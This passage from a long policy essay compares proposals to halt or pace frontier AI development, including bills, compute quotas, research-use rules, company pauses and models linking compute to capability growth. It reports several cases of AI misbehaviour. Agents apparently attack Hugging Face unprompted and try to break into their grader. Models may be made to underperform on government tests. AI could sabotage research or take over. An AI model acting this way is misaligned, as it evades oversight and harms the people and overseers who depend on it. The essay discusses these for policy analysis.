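Some of these conditions have little to do with superintelligence. Congress could meet them all, allowing construction to resume, without any progress on alignment. A dispute over electricity bills could also keep the moratorium in place after researchers had solved alignment. For people mainly concerned about extinction, the bill would provide time but does not tie the end of the halt to the danger they fear. Its enforcement powers are also modest. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance,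 but the bill sets no fines or prison terms.

The second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, deals with AI development directly. Sanders introduced it on 3 September 2026, with Representative Greg Casar as a sponsor. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The ban would be permanent. MeriTalk describes the banned systems as, among other things, surpassing human intelligence and being able to overthrow human government. It reports that a separate pause on advanced AI development would last until Congress established federal safety rules.

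A ban on systems with those abilities has the same problem that led MIRI to count operations: a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the bill would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems at every stage of their development and use. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. That is a much stronger deterrent than anything in the data centre bill, but it would work only if the agency recognised a dangerous system in time.

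Neither bill has made much progress. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed no action on the Senate version by the end of August beyond its referral to committee in March. An identical House bill, introduced on 24 June, had also gone to committee. Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress takes office in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

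### How the four proposals differ

| Proposal | What it limits | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unregistered chip clusters, some AI research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Evidence that people can build superintelligence safely |
| Plan A | All new training at first, then secret research and methods that governments ban | The United States and China, with other countries joining | Agreed rules end the halt; supervision continues until alignment is solved |
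| Data Center Moratorium Act | Building and upgrading AI data centres, and related exports | US Departments of Energy and Commerce | New laws on AI safety, jobs and data centres |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, advanced AI development temporarily | A new US agency | Federal safety rules end the pause; the ban remains |

Under the MIRI agreement, a company already running 100,000 H100s in the United States could keep serving its existing models, but it would be illegal for it to train a new frontier model for years, perhaps decades. Plan A would also stop the company's training, but would let it resume once the company published its methods. The Data Center Moratorium Act would let the company start a new frontier training run immediately on its existing chips. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause that run if it counted as advanced AI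 development, while a competitor in China could continue.

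## The case for slowing development in adjustable steps

Supporters of pacing want AI to keep advancing, but no faster than safety research and public institutions can follow. They worry that developers could lose control of their systems, but they also expect large benefits from more capable models and don't want to give those up for decades. They want governments to set limits that officials can tighten after a warning sign and loosen once safety work catches up.

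One argument for slowing AI development is that institutions change slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares them with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A legislature can spend four years on one law. In the same amount of time, Amodei writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

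### Controlling the supply of chips

Sastry and colleagues outline a production quota and a compute reserve as ways to slow the field. Both change how fast the world's stock of chips grows. The co-authors disagree about which of the measures in their paper, if any, would be desirable.

A quota on the number of chips made each year raises their price and may increase manufacturers' profits. Suppose manufacturers sell 100 chips at $25,000 each and spend $10,000 making each one, for a profit of $1.5 million. If a quota halves their sales and the price rises to $45,000, they make $1.75 million. If the price rises only to $35,000, they make $1.25 million. In both cases they have little reason to build new factories, because they couldn't sell the extra chips. If officials later lifted the quota, production would take years to recover fully. A quota that counted chips would also encourage manufacturers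 to make each chip more powerful, so regulators would need to limit total computing power instead.

With a compute reserve, a public body buys chips from manufacturers and controls how many it releases. In an example from Sastry and colleagues, the reserve fills 50% of orders and reviews that share every six months. Officials could raise it to 75% if safety research went well, or cut it to 25% if a new model did something alarming. Manufacturers would still sell everything they made, so they would keep producing and investing. The reserve could increase supply by releasing the chips it had stored.

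Buying the chips would be expensive. At $25,000 each, holding back half of the 13 million or so H100-equivalents that the world added in 2025 would have cost roughly $160 billion, about three times the total funding in the American Chips Act. Stored chips also lose value as better ones appear. If the reserve simply held back half of every order, customers could get around it by ordering twice as many chips as they wanted. The reserve could prevent this by basing each customer's share on its past purchases, but that would favour established companies.

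A quota or reserve also leaves developers free to use their chips as they like, and frontier developers could outbid other customers for new chips. More recent proposals therefore regulate how these developers use the compute they have.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes rules that the United States could adopt without China. The proposal begins with a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. They could prepare by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still make inference cheaper, but they couldn't train frontier models. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until the government can introduce rules that allow training to resume.

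One such rule would divide each company's compute. At least 70% would have to serve outside customers, and at least 25% would have to go to safety research that the company publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, including final training runs, experiments and the AI systems that help with research. The company would keep earning money from its existing models.

OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025, so the rule would cut that use to about a tenth. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective cut would be fivefold. But the amount allowed would grow with the company's total compute. If that total kept quadrupling each year, the effective amount would return to its old level in about 14 months. To keep slowing progress, the government would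 have to raise the minimums, and the group wants officials to base those increases on regular capability tests.

The group requires publication because safety research and capabilities research overlap so much that a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors. Companies could keep some code private, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors to approve further omissions. If companies had to publish everything, they might leave their best models and methods out of safety experiments, making the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a safety minimum of around 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

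Auditors with as much access as a trusted employee would check that compute listed as serving customers was used for that. A company could cheat by having an outside firm generate training data with its model and then buying the data, or by training on records of its customers' use. The proposal would ban both. A company could also make its models deliberately underperform on the government's tests, so that officials saw no reason to tighten the rules. The group thinks auditors could catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of it.

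### A minimum age for models used in research

As an alternative, the AI Futures Project proposes that only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may do or assist with AI research. Companies could keep all their compute for research, but their newest models couldn't speed that research up.

The rule's effect depends on how much each model helps to build the next. The rule changes little if the newest model is only slightly more useful than a nine-month-old one, but if each model could quickly build a much better successor, the rule would interrupt that cycle every time. In the group's modelling, progress is faster than under the compute minimums while models are relatively weak, and slower once they are highly capable. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will happen have less reason to object, since they should expect the rule to have little effect. The rule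 would also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.

Enforcement would be more intrusive than counting chips. Auditors would have to judge whether what models do inside a company counts as AI research, and decide how much additional training turns an old model into a new one. The group would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but a company could describe capabilities work as any of the three. If the exemptions proved too easy to abuse, the group would drop them.

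### A limit on risk

The AI Futures Project thinks the best long-term system would limit danger directly. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the chance that its operations over a coming period lead to catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep it below a limit. The group's example of a limit is a 1% chance per month of an AI takeover that humans cannot reverse.

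That limit is very loose. Three companies each running a 1% risk a month would together create a risk of about 40% over a year and a half. The group itself points out that the American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It doubts that companies could easily keep the risk down to even 1% a month if AI were improving itself rapidly.

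A risk limit would let companies comply in ways other than slowing down, such as choosing a less efficient but safer design or withdrawing a model that tried to influence its successor's training. They could also move faster when they had strong evidence of safety. However, there have been no AI takeovers from which assessors could calculate a rate, and companies would press them for low estimates. A government could also use an unfavourable estimate to punish a company it disliked. Proving that an assessor's judgement was biased is much harder than, for example, an auditor showing that a company used 60% of its compute for customers when the law required 70%.

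The group's members disagree about whether to begin aggressive pacing now. They all support it from roughly the point when companies would rather dismiss every human software engineer than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Before then, they want companies and government to test the rules, starting with a safety minimum of 5 to 20%.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essays

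The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals a week after the publication of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter signed by more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not say when anyone should use these tools to slow development.

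On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to slow AI development. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn more from today's models, so they could put extra time to use. He hopes to gain a year or two for alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability.

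Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. The agents also tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. That is a forecast, but the attack did show that agents could cooperate on something their developer had not asked for.

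He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. Infobae notes that this lets outsiders check on the company without slowing it down. An agreement among competitors would need an exemption from American antitrust law, which treats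 many agreements to restrict competition as illegal. Amodei compared an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thought it barely possible.

Other developers quickly supported Amodei. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman promising to admit evaluators too, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calling the direction correct. Governments were much less welcoming. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* saw the proposal as a way to hold back Chinese AI.

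Amodei turned to legislation on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He proposes a law with five elements, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out in detail:

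- Companies would assess risks when they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
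- Regulators could block models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The 90-day waiting period is a milder version of the nine-month rule. If a company trained a much better model every four months, its capabilities researchers would lack the newest model three-quarters of the time under the waiting period. Under the nine-month rule, they would always be two or three models behind.

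### Limits on capability instead of compute

According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps for controlling the pace. This fits the opening of his November essay, where he writes that the danger depends on how carefully a company trains, examines and safeguards its models. Two models can take the same compute to train and differ greatly in safety. His thresholds would let a company proceed if its safeguards were good enough, whereas a fixed compute cap would stop careful and careless developers at the same point.

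In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the research organisation LawAI recommends using a compute threshold to decide which models need closer examination, because training compute does not track every risk. It also recommends updating the threshold as algorithms improve.

But a model's abilities are uncertain until after training, which is why MIRI counts operations instead of using capability thresholds. To block training at a capability threshold, officials would have to predict a model's abilities from smaller models or test it partway through training. Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and gives no values for them. He still wants to restrict compute abroad, through controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to data centres.

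Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's second essay. It treats the gap between human and machine intelligence as a danger in itself, because even an AI system with the right goals might escape human control if people could no longer understand it. The company therefore wants to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, and to raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

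OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to each word that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The logarithm of perplexity is the same prediction error that scaling laws describe, so developers can estimate it before a large run. A limit on perplexity would therefore work somewhat like a compute cap that automatically tightens as algorithms improve.

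The measure has serious gaps. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI calculates its figures from internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A limit on perplexity alone would also miss some improvements that make models better at research.

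Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but he and OpenAI disagree about who should enforce a limit. He wants a law, while OpenAI proposes standards agreed among developers, with no specific role for government. OpenAI's proposal doesn't include a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Developers had already been discussing the problem for weeks. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman presented three proposals to his staff in October, and the outlet expected it would be difficult to get all the frontier companies to agree.

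### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group in September 2026. Later that month it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company says this came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

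Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that small-scale research continues. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving over 100 more. It has also held back the general release of some models until it can better detect misuse. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei admits this is far shorter than the wait he wants the law to require.

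Outsiders can confirm little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. Some evidence does support its claim of a delay. Anthropic had already told investors, in its 26 October share-sale filing, that it was postponing a new frontier model by more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. Meanwhile, customers kept receiving new products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

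Embedded evaluators could fill some of these gaps. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes a review in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. At that speed, Anthropic would make what was previously a year's progress in about 26 weeks, or 32 weeks even if the delay pushed all of that progress back by six weeks.

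METR could tell the public about the speed-up because Anthropic had given it access. But Anthropic withheld much of the underlying evidence for commercial reasons, according to TechCrunch, as cited by Diario TI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators with partial access may be able to confirm that a large training run has stopped but miss smaller research that makes the next run more effective.

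### Who should control the pace

Some critics think no authority should decide how fast a field advances. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. Officials with power over the pace of development could favour a political ally, delay a company that had criticised them, or slow useful research for years out of excessive caution.

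Amodei replies that voluntary restraint isn't enough, since a single company that ignored it could endanger the public. He wants binding rules like those for aircraft and medicines. The comparison supports independent testing, but his proposal goes further than ordinary product regulation because it would let officials stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

The design of the rules affects how much discretion officials have. The AI Futures Project argues that compute minimums are harder to misuse than risk limits, because the same percentages apply to every frontier company. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing controls regularly and using compute limits only where a risk justifies acting in advance. These safeguards would limit officials' discretion, but a government could still choose which companies to inspect most closely,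 and a compute reserve could still decide whose orders to fill.

The worry that the rules would favour large companies is harder to dismiss. Amodei would exempt smaller firms, but start-ups approaching the frontier would need the evaluators, audits and security that Anthropic and OpenAI already have. The 70% rule would be a bigger obstacle, because a new company with no customers couldn't meet it. Lawmakers could exempt newcomers, but established developers might then move their research into new companies.

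Large companies may also use their influence to weaken regulation. Diario TI reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI accuses Anthropic of lobbying for minimal oversight, and that a draft bill from the company, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. Amodei's November essay opposes overriding them. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could stop companies from writing them to look good. If he is right, a company could satisfy the regulator without becoming safer or slowing down.

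People who want a halt think even well-enforced pacing would leave the main danger in place. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar responds to Amodei by again calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A regulator that only set the pace could eventually let a company build such a system because it judged the safeguards adequate, and if it was wrong, the mistake might be impossible to undo.

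### Six questions behind the disagreement

The choice between subsidy, a halt and pacing depends on six questions. How closely does AI progress follow compute, given that better algorithms can do more with the same chips? Has public support for semiconductors already sped AI up, or did it pay for factories that companies would have built anyway? How have limits on compute affected the countries and companies they target? After a government lifts a limit, does progress stay behind or quickly catch up using accumulated chips? Would rivals overtake a country that slowed down? And would the time gained reduce the danger enough to justify delaying AI's benefits?

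## How closely AI progress follows compute

If AI progress closely follows compute, governments can change its speed by changing the supply of chips. But if better algorithms can replace chips, subsidies and restrictions will both achieve less than their supporters expect. The most direct estimate, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), is that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of AI agents' capabilities.

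They measure ability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data, measures time horizons mainly on software tasks.

### From compute to time horizon

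The model has seven quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Y* | Time horizon at 50% reliability |
| *C* | Training compute |
| *E* | Experimental compute |
| *A* | Algorithmic efficiency, or how far each operation goes compared with an older method |
| *λ* | How strongly extra experimental compute speeds up the discovery of better algorithms |
| *β* | How quickly improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better |
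| *γ* | The percentage by which the horizon lengthens when *A* × *C* rises by 1% |

The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling either one has the same effect. *F* can be any smooth function:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Algorithms improve as researchers run experiments, with *k* as a constant:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

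growth of *A* = *k* × *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

This rate is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If experimental compute speeds up, efficiency speeds up too, until the growing difficulty of finding new ideas catches up. Whitfill and his co-authors calculate that half of this adjustment takes only months while compute is growing so quickly. After that:

growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*

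The horizon grows with both training compute and efficiency:

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

If developers keep dividing their research and development compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate, and the equation becomes:

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic. Compute that grows fivefold a year has a rate of ln 5, or 1.61, and compute that grows 2.2-fold a year has a rate of 0.79, so a fall from fivefold to 2.2-fold annual growth roughly halves the rate.

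From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which in this model means *γ* was constant. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at 0.454 and take 0.95 for *λ*/*β* from earlier work on OpenAI. At these values, 1% more research and development compute eventually lengthens the horizon by about 0.9%. Slightly more than half of that gain comes from bigger training runs and the rest from experiments. If a law froze the size of training runs but let experimental compute keep growing, the horizon would therefore still grow almost half as fast as before.

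### How well the evidence supports the model

To test whether *γ* is constant, Whitfill and his co-authors compared models from two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer had trained its models with nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. If *γ* is constant, a plot of horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line with the same slope for both families.

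The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. Once each model family and benchmark was given its own starting level, one shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The largest models did somewhat worse than this slope predicted. One reason may be that Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of data, which wastes some of the larger models' compute. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%.

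The test supports only the first half of the model. Because it compares models with the same algorithms, it cannot show whether more experimental compute produces better algorithms. The matching trends from 2019 to 2025 don't establish this either, since AI companies' workforces also grew exponentially and could have caused some of the progress.

The model assumes that research labour, whether human or AI, is not the bottleneck. Whitfill et al. tested how much this assumption matters by giving labour two-thirds of the weight in research and assuming that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Other estimates put staff growth at about 2.3-fold a year, which would lower the reduction to roughly 40%. If AI systems began to supply much more research labour, progress would depend less on compute than the model predicts.

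### What a change in compute growth would do

Whitfill and his co-authors applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its computing budget, in which growth continues near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under that projection, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 if compute kept to its earlier trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years. It is longer because AI systems reach a given horizon later at the higher reliability, so more of the progress remains to be made when compute growth slows.

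These dates assume that the horizon would otherwise double about every seven months, but it has recently grown faster. If the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months while compute grows fivefold a year, reaching a work month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months. If a restriction cuts compute growth to 2.2-fold a year, each doubling takes eight months and the same progress takes about 27 months.

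A restriction that strong would have to cut chip production by more than half. If chip output in 2025 had been halved, the world's stock of AI compute would still have doubled instead of tripling. If growth in developers' compute had slowed in the same proportion, a four-month doubling time would have become 6.3 months, and reaching a work month would have taken about 21 months. It would have taken less time if developers had outbid other customers for chips.

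A subsidy that adds compute once has a much smaller effect than one that keeps raising the growth rate. If compute is already growing fivefold a year, an extra 10% brings progress forward by about three weeks, because developers would soon have had that much anyway. A one-time doubling brings it forward by about five months. To keep gaining time, a government would have to keep adding compute faster than the market does.

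Diminishing returns would make a slowdown last longer. When Whitfill and his co-authors let *γ* fall as compute rises, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Under the same assumption, each further increase in compute from a subsidy would produce less progress.

### Whether the recent trend fits

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the horizon measured by METR doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023. The slower rate fits the model well, since the estimates above imply that fivefold annual growth in compute would double the horizon about every 180 days. Compute would have to grow nearly ninefold a year to double it every 131 days.

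Nobody has shown that compute grew that fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute since 2010 and 3.3-fold growth in the world's AI chips, but warns that data on training individual models since 2024 are scarce. Developers may have increased their research compute faster than outsiders know, but the available figures suggest that something besides compute sped up the trend.

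Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, could account for much of the difference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though it made inference more expensive. With a *γ* of 0.454, a tenfold increase would multiply the horizon by 2.8, compared with the 3.6-fold gap that opens between the faster and slower trends over two years. If reasoning was a one-time gain, the trend should slow again unless researchers find another improvement of similar size.

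AI systems may also be speeding up AI research, but the trend alone cannot confirm this. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI progress has become self-sustaining. Capability can grow rapidly because inputs are rising quickly, and a self-sustaining process can start slowly.

OpenAI's GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 even though it probably took less training compute, according to Epoch AI. This is compatible with the model of AI progress, in which efficiency can rise by more than training compute falls. OpenAI could find more efficient methods because it spends most of its research and development compute on experiments. The size of the largest training run is therefore a poor guide to the pace of progress for governments that want to limit or speed up that progress. A subsidy could speed it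 up by paying for experiments, even if nobody trained a larger model.

### How far better algorithms depend on scale

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by working out how much extra compute should have improved models and attributing the rest of the improvement to better methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this with over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute contributed more to the improvement than better algorithms did.

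Later estimates vary widely, partly because they cover different things. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training at the scale of notable 2023 models | 2.1-fold |
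| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training with only 10^16 operations | About 1.3-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages of training, inferred from time horizons | 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) |
| Anson Ho (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues | All stages of training | 10-fold |

The differences would greatly affect a law with a fixed limit in FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume threefold yearly progress. After a little over four years at that rate, the largest run that MIRI's proposed agreement leaves unmonitored would match today's smallest banned run. This would take about six years at 2.1-fold yearly progress and two years at tenfold.

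Gundlach and colleagues questioned the idea of a single rate of progress by training small models with one newer component removed at a time and measuring how much more compute each model needed to reach the same error. Most components saved less than half of the compute. Their savings also overlapped, so a combination that should have been 21.7 times as efficient as the older design was only 7.9 times. Small improvements like these could not add up to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

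Gundlach and colleagues found much larger gains when they changed the scale. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which process text one word at a time. Transformers, which replaced them, process all the words of a training passage in parallel. In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's error falls faster as compute rises, so its advantage grows with scale.

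They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the scale of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352-fold |
| Choosing a better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other improvements they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two gains depend on scale and, measured logarithmically, make up 88% of the total, so much of what earlier work recorded as algorithmic progress would not have happened without growing compute. But the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and a small error in the slope would change it greatly. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test improvements in training data or the reasoning methods that developers introduced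 after 2023.

If the finding holds, a restriction on compute would slow progress both by shrinking the models developers train and by reducing what they gain from each new algorithm. Developers might also fail to discover some algorithms, because a method that works best at large scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment. The finding also suggests that a subsidy would do more for frontier progress if it funded one large cluster than if it spread the same compute across many small ones. Universities with small clusters could take part in AI research but would not see the full benefit of the methods that large developers use.

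In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found that some progress doesn't depend on scale. They tested two sizes of a small language model and found that combining several improvements that should work at any scale gave the same performance with up to 3.5 times less compute. Methods designed for large models made the smaller ones worse and made roughly no difference as size increased. They conclude that limits on hardware can slow progress but not stop it, and cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example of strong results from restricted hardware. A 3.5-fold gain equals about nine months of compute growth at a rate of fivefold a year. To offset a long restriction, researchers would have to keep finding gains of that size.

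Researchers might also adapt to a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. If compute is fixed at 10, capability can never exceed 100, however good the algorithms become. But they point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. Under a lasting limit, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work better in small training runs. Evidence from years of rapid compute growth may therefore overstate how much a long restriction would slow algorithmic progress.

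### Whether labour can replace compute

A developer short of chips could hire more researchers, or use AI systems as researchers, to choose and design its experiments more carefully. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of labour rises by 1% relative to compute, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible increases its ratio of compute to labour by *σ*%. A common formula for research effort uses this number:

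effort = [*w* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *w*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*K* is research compute, *L* is labour and *w* is the weight on compute. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and a company increases its labour a thousandfold without adding chips. Research effort rises about 330-fold if *σ* is 2.58, but less than doubles if *σ* is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite answers from two versions of the formula. One uses the amount of research compute. The other uses the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that this compute can run, since researchers may need larger experiments as models grow.

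| | Research compute counted directly | Compute counted in near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated *σ* | 2.58 | −0.10, statistically no different from zero |
| Can labour replace compute? | Yes, easily | Hardly at all |
| When research can keep accelerating on fixed compute | If *λ* is greater than *β* | Only if improvements get easier to find over time (*β* below zero) |

Both answers come from the same change in prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, as they would if compute and employees were good substitutes. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't easily use people instead.

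The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which the second version is supposed to measure. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues, although the two studies may divide training from research differently.

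*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the disagreement between the two versions the empirical crux of the debate over self-improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle it by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips.

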